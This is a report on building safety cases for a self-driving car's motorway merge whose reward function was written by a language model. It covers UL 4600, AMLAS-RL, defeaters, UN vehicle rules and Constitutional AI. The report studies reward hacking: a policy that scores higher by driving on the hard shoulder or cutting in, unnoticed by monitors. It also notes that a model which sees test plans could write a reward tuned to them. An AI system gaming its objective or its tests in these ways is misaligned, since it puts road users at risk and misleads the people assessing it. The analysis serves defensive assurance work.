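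Waymo's Critic reviews tens of billions of simulated miles, but the company maintains that nothing can replace driverless miles on real roads, which reveal situations that "humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over". For the merge, this is a reason for a limited release on a few slip roads, with an outside check on every merge, before the team relies on the simulated rate elsewhere.

### A reference driver as a yardstick

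The team also needs a standard of good driving that is independent of the objective and the critic. Waymo compares its Driver's collision avoidance with that of a reference driver, a model of a person who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". If the reference driver would have avoided a crash that the car did not, the car has not met the standard, however high its reward.

A reference driver is most useful when someone else creates the danger. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and substituted the Waymo Driver for each driver involved. The Waymo Driver avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the one who had to respond. In a bad merge, the automated car starts the conflict, and its decision to enter the gap matters more than its quick reactions. The team should therefore also put the reference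 driver in the vehicle behind.

The R1 formula contains a simple reference driver, who reacts after one second and brakes at 3 m/s². For a speed difference of 10 m/s, it requires a gap of 32 metres. A driver looking at a phone might take 2.5 seconds to react. To avoid a collision in the remaining distance, less than 7 metres, that driver must brake at about 7.5 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road. Waymo notes that nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so their crash rate can't be calculated and used as a benchmark. If the merge team wants to allow for the slower driver, R1 would have to require 47 metres. The engineer who signed the braking limit should decide whether to make that change.

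## Writing and assessing the safety case

The merge team now has a provenance record, a tested reward and the results of many thousands of merges. It still has to explain in the safety case why this evidence shows that the car is safe. The developer starts with a top-level claim, such as "our vehicles are sufficiently safe to be on public roads," an example that Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, gave Mobility Engineering. The developer then divides this claim into smaller ones until a test result or document can support each directly.

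### What UL 4600 requires

Chapters 5 to 17 of UL 4600 contain the topics that a safety case must cover, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. A developer can exclude a difficult condition from the operational design domain, but must then argue that the exclusion is safe. For example, a developer who excludes snow must still deal with snow that falls without warning during a trip, according to the standard's scope as given in GlobalSpec's *UL Standard for Safety Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). If the merge team excludes slip roads where parked vehicles block the hard shoulder, it has to show that the car recognises such a slip road before entering it.

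According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, UL 4600 contains neither pass/fail criteria nor acceptable levels of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes the standard's definition of "safe" as having an acceptable remaining risk "as defined by the safety case". The developer who writes the safety case therefore decides what "safe" means. The merge team could set its limit at 60 R1 violations per million merges or at 6,000. An assessor can ask for the reasons behind the number, but the standard provides no limit to compare it with.

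The current edition's scope covers the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased training data, defects in engineering tools, and tool qualification. It does not mention reward functions or AI systems that write them. We can infer that a flawed machine-generated reward function still belongs in the safety case, because the scope includes tool defects and describes the lists of prompts as non-exhaustive.

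However, the scope of UL 4600 excludes ethical issues, such as "evaluating comparative severity of different loss event scenarios". A reward function expresses this kind of evaluation in numbers. Without the braking penalty, the merge reward is R = S − 50·C − 60·V, which subtracts more points for a short gap than for a collision. The short-gap penalty is this large because it has to exceed the points that a drive can earn, but the developer has to justify that choice without help from UL 4600.

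The standard could include more specific rules for objectives. For perception, the draft the committee voted on before the first edition required developers to report at least the rates of missed objects and false detections, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). A rule requiring developers to report a reward's break-even collision risk could take the same form. The committee is also considering an annex with an example safety case, which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Artificial Intelligence UL 4600 Standard for Safety Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2026) lists on the agenda for 23 April 2026.

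According to Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the independent assessor mainly audits whether the finished safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. The people who worked on a generated reward could therefore be the only ones who judge whether it is adequate. The merge team should ask the independent assessor to examine the reward as well. Outsiders will still learn little, because the assessment report describes how far the developer met the standard but does not reveal the safety case.

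### Checking the claims after release

UL 4600 requires developers to keep testing their claims with safety performance indicators. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and is linked to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can also be false while its indicator looks normal.

Suppose the merge team claims at most 60 R1 violations per million merges, and the fleet makes 100,000 merges a week. At that limit, the team would expect six violations a week. It sets the alarm at 12 to avoid reacting to chance. If the true rate doubles to 120 per million, there is still a 46% chance that no alarm sounds in a given week, and a 5% chance that none sounds for four weeks. (This assumes that violations occur independently.)

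Developers need leading indicators, which can warn them before a serious loss, as well as lagging indicators, which detect problems from events such as crashes. Ratiu and colleagues give unexpected fail-safe activations as an example of a leading indicator. The equivalent for the merge is how often the runtime monitor overrides the policy. If overrides become more frequent after retraining, the new reward may be favouring shorter gaps.

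UL 4600 also requires developers to link indicator data to the configuration that produced them. For the merge, the configuration should include the reward and any critic, so that poor early results under a new reward are not obscured by good results from an old one.

Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If a merge ends in a crash and neither the override rate nor the R1 count gave any warning, the team needs better indicators.

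### Where the objective enters AMLAS

UL 4600 does not prescribe how to argue that a learned component is safe. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York set out one method, AMLAS, in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. AMLAS has six stages, each with a template for part of the argument. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) apply it to a stop-sign detector in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. Imrie and colleagues, also at York, adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

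| Stage | AMLAS | AMLAS-RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Assign system safety requirements to the component | No change |
| 2. Requirements | Turn them into measurable requirements for the model | Also identify requirements that conflict with the main aim |
| 3. Data | Collect relevant, accurate, balanced and complete data | Write plans for training, internal testing and verification |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and record the reasons for design decisions | Also design the reward and record it |
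| 5. Verification | Test the model independently on new data | Also test for reward hacking, using measures other than the reward |
| 6. Deployment | Check the model within the whole system | Also log sequences of actions that lead to failures |

The stop-sign detector learns from labelled images, and its training objective is to match the labels. The AMLAS template for stage 4 has claims about the type of model, its parameters and the development process, but none specifically about the objective. In the merge, the reward specifies much of what the developer wants, so the safety case should include a separate claim about it.

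Imrie and colleagues introduce the reward in stage 4, after the team has settled the safety requirements. But they suggest considering in stage 2 whether engineers could express each requirement in a reward, because any difficulty would reveal a problem early. They also treat reward hacking as a possible sign that the requirements lacked detail. If the merge policy learned to drive along the hard shoulder, the team would have to correct the reward and also write a requirement about where the car may drive.

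In AMLAS-RL, an independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers are not allowed to see it while they build the system. This implies that the team must also keep the plan from a language model that writes the reward, since a model that saw the plan could write a reward suited to the planned tests.

Formal verification can fail if someone writes the wrong formula. Imrie and colleagues built a mathematical model of their delivery vehicle and checked it against formulas for the safety requirements. They numbered the vehicle's states, with 2 for a collision and 3 for reaching the destination, but the printed formulas swap them. Taken literally, the formulas require a collision in at least 60% of missions and an arrival in at most 10%. The reported results, 60.4% arrivals and 5.8% collisions, suggest that the software used the right numbers. AMLAS guards against such errors in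 stage 5, where the developer must justify that the formal properties represent the intent of the requirement.

### A safety case for the merge

The top-level claim for the merge could be that the car joins motorways in its operational design domain without unreasonable risk. The fragment below supports this claim with four sub-claims. Each has one piece of evidence and one possible defeater (a reason to doubt the claim).

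| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin known:** the team knows what produced the reward and why it chose that candidate | A signed provenance record listing all 40 candidates | Engineers also ran the generator without logging it |
| **Objective adequate:** the reward ranks safe merges above unsafe ones | It agrees with a safety expert on five of six pairs of drives | In the sixth pair, driving along the hard shoulder scores 50 and a patient merge 39 |
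| **Behaviour acceptable:** the policy violates R1 in fewer than 60 merges per million | No violations in 50,000 new simulated merges | The simulated radar detects motorcycles that a real radar misses |
| **Changes controlled:** the team repeats the tests after every change that could affect the policy | A release procedure that requires new tests when the reward file's hash changes | Doubling the length of a simulated drive makes a cut-in score 45, but the hash stays the same |

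*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. A claim with an undercutting defeater may still be true.

The hard-shoulder drive rebuts the claim that the objective is adequate, so the team has to change the reward. It could redefine S to count only the seconds when the car is at target speed, in a motorway lane and at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front. Driving on the shoulder or tailgating would then earn nothing. The justification for the weight of 60 still holds, because the new S cannot be larger than the old one.

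The new definition may create another loophole. If another vehicle cuts in ahead, the car earns no reward until the distance increases again, so the policy might learn to brake sharply even with a vehicle behind it. V would not detect this because it checks the gap only when the car crosses the lane line. The team therefore has to search for loopholes again before it retrains the policy.

The missed motorcycle weakens the behaviour claim. The policy may well meet its limit on real roads, but the simulated merges cannot show that it does. Twenty cars with a separate rear sensor, each making ten merges a day, would need about eight months to complete 50,000 merges. Until then, the developer could argue that a runtime monitor with its own means of detecting motorcycles keeps the risk acceptable.

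The remaining two defeaters are easier to deal with. The vendor's usage bill can show whether any runs went unlogged, and the release procedure can also cover the length of the drive and the other simulator settings.

The team should keep all four defeaters on record after resolving them. In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues propose a standard document for this, because developers describe defeaters inconsistently and reviewers have trouble assessing them. A card for the hard-shoulder drive could stop an engineer from bringing the loophole back by simplifying S two years later.

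A process certificate could support the claim about changes and perhaps the one about origin, but hardly the one about the objective.

### Whether authorship matters

Suppose two merge projects have identical reward files, one written by an engineer and the other by a language model, and both rewards have passed the same test. One could argue that both deserve the same verdict, regardless of who wrote them. UL describes UL 4600 as technology neutral and flexible about the design process, which fits this view, although UL does not discuss who writes an objective. The flawed driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined also show that human authorship is a poor guarantee of a sound reward.

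The same test result can still be weaker evidence for the generated file than for the engineer's. If the team picked the generated file from 40 candidates and the engineer wrote only one, a bad reward had more chances to pass by luck. This difference comes from selection, so it would also arise if an engineer tried 40 rewards. It largely disappears once both files pass a new test that played no part in choosing them.

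One could also insist that a person be able to explain and answer for each requirement. Nobody appears to have argued this for reward functions, but Paterson and colleagues come close when they ask developers to record the reasons for their design decisions. They also observe that replacing human decisions with machine learning means making explicit what people normally leave implicit. In the merge example, someone has to decide how much risk to the driver behind is acceptable to reduce delay. UL 4600 leaves such questions open, and a language model cannot take responsibility for the answers.

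An engineer can take responsibility for a reward they did not write by adopting the generated formula, checking the arithmetic behind the weights and signing it. An assessor could test whether the engineer understands the reward by describing ten new pairs of drives and asking which drive in each pair scores higher. Someone guessing would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts.

A third possibility is to ignore the objective and rely on the car's behaviour and on monitoring. Bloomfield and Rushby come closest to this view when they argue that a well-assured guard lets developers assume little about the AI it guards. Behaviour is the most direct evidence, and without it no other sub-claim in the fragment would be enough. But people have to know what to look for. The monitor and the R1 indicator would both miss a car on the hard shoulder, whereas an engineer who reads the reward can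 spot the loophole. Evidence about the objective is therefore most useful for behaviour that nobody has thought to test or that is too rare to count.

For the merge, an assessor should accept a machine-generated objective only if the developer names a person who is responsible for it and can defend its trade-offs, and provides fresh tests that the generator did not influence.

### Confirmation bias

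All of this assumes that the developer searches honestly for defeaters. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among her objections. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't.

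Critics of safety cases often cite the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers" and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod loss to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

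Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that some criticisms of safety cases rest on false premises, such as the idea that developers write them only at the end of a project. They accept confirmation bias as a credible concern. Hobbs (2015) is more pessimistic in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, citing research indicating that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

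Peter Ladkin, of the University of Bielefeld, was more sceptical of Leveson's argument. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on a system-safety mailing list, he asked why "civilian-aerospace DERs don't suffer from it in spades". DERs are engineers who check aircraft designs on behalf of the American regulator, and many work for the manufacturers. The comparison only partly applies to UL 4600, because DERs check designs against detailed public rules, while a developer under UL 4600 sets its own acceptance criteria and so has more room to argue for the conclusion it wants.

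Several proposals try to limit developers' bias. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) accepts that developers will argue for the strongest possible case, and recommends a dialectical search for defeaters to counter this. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) considers outside reviewers a good defence but notes that they usually become involved only occasionally and late. It proposes recording defeaters throughout the work and describes a "countercase", a safety case for the opposite of the top-level claim. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that, without a method, the search for defeaters can itself suffer from confirmation bias and depend too much on each reviewer's expertise.

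The merge team could give two engineers from another project a month to write the countercase, arguing that the car joins motorways dangerously. They would draw on the highest-scoring unsafe drives, complaints from other drivers and any merges the monitor had to stop. A weak argument after a serious attempt would be better evidence of safety than another favourable test chosen by the merge team.

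### Language models as authors and critics

Developers can also ask a language model to draft the safety case or look for defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) summarises earlier results. GPT-4 had moderate success in drafting safety cases in 2023, limited by incomplete knowledge of the field. In a 2025 comparison, Odu and colleagues found such drafts "relatively good" but not sufficient to certify mission-critical systems without human intervention. *CoDefeater* (2024) showed preliminary success in using language models to find defeaters.

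Rohlinger and colleagues studied 171 defeaters that an earlier team had generated with AI. The defeaters concerned safety cases for an adaptive cruise control system and for the machinery that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Two safety experts had rated each defeater from 0 to 2 on whether it stated what was wrong, where in the safety case the problem lay, and why it mattered.

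The experts often disagreed. For the cruise control system, they gave the same rating for "why" to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Given how often each expert used each rating, chance alone would have produced 57%. Their agreement on "where" was better, but still only moderate. One generated defeater was that nobody had analysed the internal workings of the radar and machine-learning system. It received a 2 for "why" but a 0 for "where", because it did not identify a specific claim.

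Rohlinger and colleagues then trained classifiers to do the rating. The classifiers matched individual experts more consistently than the experts matched each other, with an average F1 score of 0.84 (1 would be perfect). But they learned from defeaters the experts had agreed on, which were probably the easier ones. The ratings also measure how specific and reasonable an objection looks, so a false objection could get the top rating if it was clear and specific. A merge team should therefore not let such a classifier decide which defeaters to ignore.

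These results come from old language models. Current ones would probably write better arguments and objections, but better writing could also make errors in a safety case harder to notice. If a model writes an unsound argument that the reward is adequate and a reviewer believes it, the flaw ends up in vehicles on the road. An unfounded defeater only wastes a little of someone's time. Checking 171 defeaters at 20 minutes each would take 57 hours, which is not much for a function rated ASIL D. The merge team should therefore be more willing to use language models to find objections than to write the argument.

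A model's failure to find defeaters is not evidence that none exist. Rohlinger and colleagues cite Graydon's warning that generic searches for defeaters may not replace safety analysis. The team should give the model the hazard analysis, recordings of bad merges and reports of incidents involving other companies' cars, as well as the paragraph of English that produced the reward.

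## What vehicle regulators ask for and what they would need

Under UL 4600, the developer arranges its own assessment. Type approval adds a public authority, and new UN rules make the safety case the main document that authority examines. For the merge, the authority may see the reward only if it knows to ask for it.

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) approved the first global rules for automated driving, in two legal forms with much the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a GTR as a non-binding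 template, which each country decides whether and how to put into its own law.

R185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do, so it will probably take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an estimate of about a month.

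### What the two rules require

A manufacturer needs a safety case and an audited safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the ADS's life. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulator is credible. After the sale, it must monitor its vehicles, notify the authority quickly of critical events and report wider trends at intervals.

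Few of these duties include a numerical requirement. A co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The session report is in *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rulemaking.

The general standard is safety "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US car makers, objects that the January 2026 draft of GTR 26 has no objective criteria for measuring this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance that lets manufacturers choose the method. They may compare the ADS with a reference driver, analyse its behaviour in another way, or do both, but should explain their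 choice and allow for national differences. WP.29 may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

The merge team would therefore have to explain why a careful driver would not make the vehicle behind brake harder than 3 m/s². It would also have to consider where the car will drive, because a single approval under the 1958 agreement can be accepted in many countries. If motorway traffic moves at 40 m/s (144 km/h) rather than 30, a car joining at 25 m/s needs 58 metres behind it under R1 instead of 14. A policy trained only on slower traffic may never have encountered that situation.

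The January draft also required that the ADS's driving "shall not cause collisions". Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, notes that the draft also covers unreasonable disruption to traffic flow. A cut-in that makes the driver behind brake hard but causes no crash complies with the collision provision but may breach the disruption provision. Neither provision includes a braking limit in these descriptions, so R1 would still be the developer's own interpretation. The cut-in would not meet the reporting thresholds the Alliance describes, which are medical attention for injury and a tow for damage. The authority might learn of such cut-ins only from periodic reports, and only if the manufacturer counts them.

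### AI, documentation and traceability

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, points out that GTR 26 does not mandate any specific technology. This suggests that a developer may use a machine-generated objective if the safety case supports the result.

According to the Alliance's section-by-section comments, the required safety case contains a system description, a safety concept and an argument that connects claims to evidence. The Alliance complains that this reveals design choices and the rationale behind safety-critical engineering decisions. The weights in the merge reward are such decisions, so an authority could reasonably expect the safety case to include them. In its own comments, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) reads the safety management provisions as calling for traceable records of safety decisions and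 their rationale.

Both subjects came up during drafting. GlobalAutoRegs lists a Canadian paper from November 2025 on verifying the traceability of safety claims. It also lists a paper by CLEPA and OICA, the associations of parts suppliers and car makers, to clarify a statement about the use of AI. They had revised the paper twice by 19 December. In September, WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, proposed guidance on assessing AI datasets. No title on the list from February to December 2025 mentions a reward or a training objective.

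A complete trace of the claims can also leave out the objective. The merge team could trace the claim "the car leaves enough room behind it" to R1 and then to 50,000 simulated merges without a violation. That trace would be complete without including the reward. An assessor who follows every claim to its evidence could approve the car without learning that a language model chose how to weigh speed against safety.

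Japan has raised a related problem for end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. Its October 2026 paper, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, cites limited visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding root causes after an accident. Japan proposes to identify the issues, discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and then amend the rules. An assessor cannot read the planning logic of an end-to-end model. If the developer trained it with readable reward code, that code may be the clearest available statement of what the car was trained to do, which is a good reason to include objectives in this work.

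### The WP.29 group on AI

A separate informal group at WP.29 is writing a reference document on AI in regulated vehicle safety systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the group's April 2026 catalogue lists 23 risks across five stages: specification, model architecture and training, data, verification and validation, and monitoring in use. The merge reward could go wrong in at least two of these stages. It could leave out the driver behind, which is a fault of specification, or its code could rest on a misreading of a simulator variable, which is a fault of training.

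Also in April, Britain proposed adding six organisational risks, including a lack of independence between development and verification, ineffective change management, and poor management of the AI supply chain. All of these could affect a generated objective, for example if one language model wrote both the reward and its tests, or if a vendor replaced the model between two runs. The draft that went to WP.29 in June, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, lists seven risks that apply to the whole life of a system. One of them, insufficient documentation and traceability, was not among Britain's six.

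The summaries of these drafts do not mention reward functions, critics or training objectives. They list perception, planning, motion control and end-to-end systems as driving uses, and these all run in the vehicle. The April draft defines AI-based systems as "connectionist systems trained using machine learning algorithms", which would include a language model, but the group may not have been thinking of development tools.

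There is still time to add them. WP.29 extended the group's mandate by a year, and the formal document is due in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group has drafted a form for requesting changes to the text. Someone could use it to request that the specification stage cover what the training rewards and who or what decided that. The document would be a reference rather than a binding rule, but assessors may well use it to decide what to ask.

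### National and regional rules

European Union Regulation 2022/1426 already sets type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The rules cover safety management, traffic scenarios, the manufacturer's safety concept and results from virtual testing. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add R185 to its approval system.

Most of the duties that the EU's AI Act (2024) sets for high-risk AI do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules on AI safety components. One of those requirements is that the technical documentation for a high-risk system must describe "what the system is designed to optimise for", along with key design choices and their rationale. If the Commission added that requirement to Regulation 2022/1426, a manufacturer would have to describe the system's training objective whether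 a person or a machine wrote it.

China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. A Chinese delegate had told WP.29's automated-driving group in January that the national rules build on the GTR draft but add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

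The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for ADS in force, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and safety management, and will take comments until at least 31 July 2027. Companies must already report certain crashes to NHTSA within five days and other ADS crashes monthly. So a federal official would probably see the merge reward only during an investigation, after something had gone wrong.

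Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorisation for self-driving to ordinary vehicle approval and uses a careful and competent human driver as its benchmark. The Act makes it an offence for a company to withhold or falsify certain safety information. Withholding a known flaw in a reward function could therefore be an offence, if the flaw counts as such information. The UK government has said it expects to publish guidance on what makes a safety case sufficient, which could settle the question.

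### The evidence an authority would need

The table lists what an authority would need for the merge and compares it with what the UN rules ask for, based on the published summaries and the comments on the January draft. "Required" means that the manufacturer must provide this kind of evidence. "On request" is an inference from Sidley's account that authorities may require demonstrations, audits or extra tests to substantiate a safety claim. "Silent" means that the summaries and comments do not mention the item.

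| Evidence | In the merge | UN rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards and safety requirements | The braking limit, R1 and R2 | Required |
| Tests of the trained policy | Gaps measured in simulation, on a track and on roads | Required |
| Limits of the simulator | Whether simulated drivers brake as real ones do | Required |
| Monitoring after release | R1 violations and monitor overrides, recorded separately for each reward | Monitoring required; silent on linking results to an objective |
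| Control of suppliers | Which version of the language model the vendor supplied | Required for suppliers in general; silent on models used only in development |
| The objective itself | The reward file and drive length, or the critic's exact version | On request |
| Tests of the objective | The break-even collision risk and the highest-scoring unsafe drives | On request |
| Trace from objective to requirements | The link from the short-gap penalty to R1 | Silent on objectives, though claims need evidence |
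| Provenance | All 40 candidates and the rule for choosing one | Silent |
| Independence of the critic | Whether it shares a base model or training data with the policy | Silent |
| Responsibility for trade-offs | The engineer who accepted the weights | Silent on objectives, though safety management assigns responsibilities |

The requirement in the simulator row has become firmer. An amendment to GTR 26 that went to the June vote, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, has manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. A similar requirement for objectives would take only a short sentence. The January draft also called for a review of the safety case by someone independent of the project, but this does not address whether the critic is independent of the policy.

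A power to request evidence helps only if the assessor knows the evidence exists. The merge team's safety case could satisfy every "Required" entry without containing the word "reward". If the rules could add just one item, it should be the objective. With the reward file and the drive length, an assessor can calculate the break-even risk and score a few dangerous drives without the developer's help. If the objective is a critic, the assessor would need the developer's cooperation, because the scores are useful only with a working copy of the model and suitable examples.

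### Cost, secrecy, neutrality and competence

Car makers already consider the UN rules burdensome. The Alliance warns that extensive documentation can freeze specifications, slow improvements and take engineers away from safety work, and that the burden is heaviest for small companies. It notes that, according to the draft GTR's own preamble, quantitative data on costs are lacking.

For a generated reward, developers do most of the extra work before the authority is involved. A team that has kept a provenance record and tested its reward can submit the record and test results with little additional work. Critics take more work because someone has to collect and check examples for each hazard. An authority could limit the burden by asking for this evidence only for hazards that an independent monitor does not fully cover, which would also give developers a financial reason to build good monitors.

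Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty. The Alliance wants disclosure kept to the minimum needed, confidentiality agreements for everyone with access, and an assurance that assessors will not judge one company by what they saw at another. Reward weights are commercially sensitive because they could help a competitor copy a driving style. However, an assessor would not need to take a copy away if the developer let them run chosen drives through the reward on the developer's computers and record the scores. AAMVA proposes publishing summaries of safety cases with confidential information protected, and such a summary could include the break-even risk without the formula.

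The Alliance also fears that American courts would use safety documents against the companies that wrote them. A memo in which an engineer accepts a certain collision risk would be uncomfortable evidence after a crash. But the weights imply that risk even without a memo, and a court could ask for the reward file too. Legal protection for candid analysis might be justified, but skipping the analysis would not reduce the company's legal risk much.

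Secrecy is harder to handle when the car maker does not own the objective. In October 2026, Britain and its approval authority presented early thoughts on approving an ADS as a separate technical unit, so that a supplier could get it approved once for several vehicle types. GlobalAutoRegs' summary lists among the challenges that information might be withheld and that legal responsibility is unclear. If a supplier sold the merge function this way, the authority could examine the reward directly without disclosing it to the car maker. The car maker would then be selling a car without knowing the reward behind its merge function, so it should at least receive the break-even risk and the list of known loopholes.

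The terms of reference for the second phase of work on the UN rules require proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral. A duty to submit a "reward function" would not meet that requirement, and would not cover a policy that learned by imitating a teacher model. The rule could instead require the manufacturer to identify and justify whatever determined how the car balances safety against other aims. That wording covers generated rewards, critics, teacher models and hand-written cost functions, without presuming that machine-written objectives are worse.

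The strongest of these objections concerns the competence of assessors. The Alliance maintains that no jurisdiction can yet assess safety cases at the depth the GTR expects, and that the draft does not specify the qualifications of auditors or independent reviewers. The Alliance would let manufacturers use internal reviewers with enough organisational separation. Consumer Reports disagrees and warns that without meaningful independent evaluation a safety case risks becoming a "documentation exercise". Both could be right, because an outside reviewer who cannot recognise a bad reward function adds paperwork and little protection, while an expert colleague may share the team's assumptions.

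Mutual recognition can spread one authority's mistake to other countries. When Switzerland asked about the competence requirements for approval authorities in R185, Britain's representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants an approval, not to those that receive it. If the granting authority overlooks the 40% break-even in the merge reward, other countries may accept the car based on its work. Authorities could test their assessors by giving them ten safety cases, some with a known flaw in the objective. An assessor who finds only two of five flaws should not work alone when approving learned driving systems.

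### When a new objective needs a new approval

A language model can produce a new reward in minutes, but the UN rules do not settle when a manufacturer should return to the approval authority after changing a system's objective. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects an approved system. The work list for the second phase of R185 and GTR 26 includes "system updates and thresholds". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group responsible for that phase first meets on 7 December 2026, and its final proposals are due by January 2029.

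The Netherlands proposed a lighter approach to the AI group in October 2026. Manufacturers would run an AI management system covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring, so that model updates would not need re-approval. This would work well for routine retraining, where the team repeats an approved procedure. It would work less well when the objective changes, because a process audit does not show that the new reward favours safe merges.

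Software version numbers would not show whether the reward changed, because the policy's weights change both when the team trains it for longer on the old reward and when it trains on a new one. A hash of the reward file is a better but imperfect signal. If the team doubles every coefficient in the reward, from S − 50·C − 60·V to 2S − 100·C − 120·V, the hash changes even though the reward ranks every drive as before. The hash also stays the same when the team changes something outside the file, such as making the simulated drive longer.

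The trigger should therefore be a change in what the objective prefers or in how the car behaves. The following scheme is a proposal and does not come from any current rule:

| Change | Example in the merge | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Same preferences | More training on the same reward, or every weight doubled | The manufacturer repeats its tests and records the release |
| New preferences | The weight on short gaps falls from 60 to 40, or the team installs a new critic version | The authority reviews the objective and the changed behaviour before release |
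| New kind of objective | A critic replaces the reward code | The authority reassesses the part of the safety case that relied on readable code |
| Weaker safeguard | The monitor starts using the policy's list of nearby vehicles | The authority reassesses the monitor and everything that relied on it |
| New safety requirement or operating conditions | The braking limit rises to 4 m/s², or the car may use slip roads with a blocked hard shoulder | Fresh approval of the function |

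Under this scheme, a regenerated reward goes to the authority for review if it ranks behaviours differently from the previous one, even if the prompt is identical. The same rule applies to changes made by people, so an engineer who lowers the weight on short gaps by hand also triggers a review.

The behaviour test should apply as well, because extra training on an unchanged reward can still alter the driving. The manufacturer could replay recorded merges and send the release for review if the new policy drives differently in more than, say, 5% of them. It must compare each release with the last version the authority reviewed. If it compared each release only with its predecessor, five updates that each change 2% of merges would all pass, even though together they could change nearly 10%.

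Reviews take time, and the Alliance complains that the GTR sets no deadline for them and no process for appeals. If the merge policy turns out to cut in on motorcycles, a two-month review of the fix would keep the faulty version on the road while it lasted. Exempting changes that only add a penalty would be risky, because a change that looks stricter can make driving less safe. The penalty on braking in the merge reward did this by making cutting in score better than stopping. A safer emergency measure is to let the manufacturer switch off the merge at once, or restrict it to quiet slip roads, while the authority examines the new objective.

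## Applying the method to general-purpose AI

The language model that wrote the merge reward is also a trained system, and other models very probably helped score its outputs during training. General-purpose models like this one write software, search the web and act on people's behalf, so their developers face the car maker's problem on a much larger scale. These developers have no equivalent of ISO 26262, but some have begun to borrow from safety engineering, most visibly the safety case.

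### How models train other models

Anthropic researchers introduced the best-known method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). A language model answered harmful requests, criticised its own answers against written principles and revised them. The researchers then trained it on the revisions. Next, the model wrote pairs of answers, and a model picked the better answer in each pair according to one of the principles. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. People wrote the principles, and an assessor can read them as easily as R1. The preference model is a critic, and it learned much of what it rewards from another model's choices.

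Other developers have since adopted similar methods. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), OpenAI described a judge model that reads the company's safety policies and scores answers during training. According to the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude uses the text to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers.

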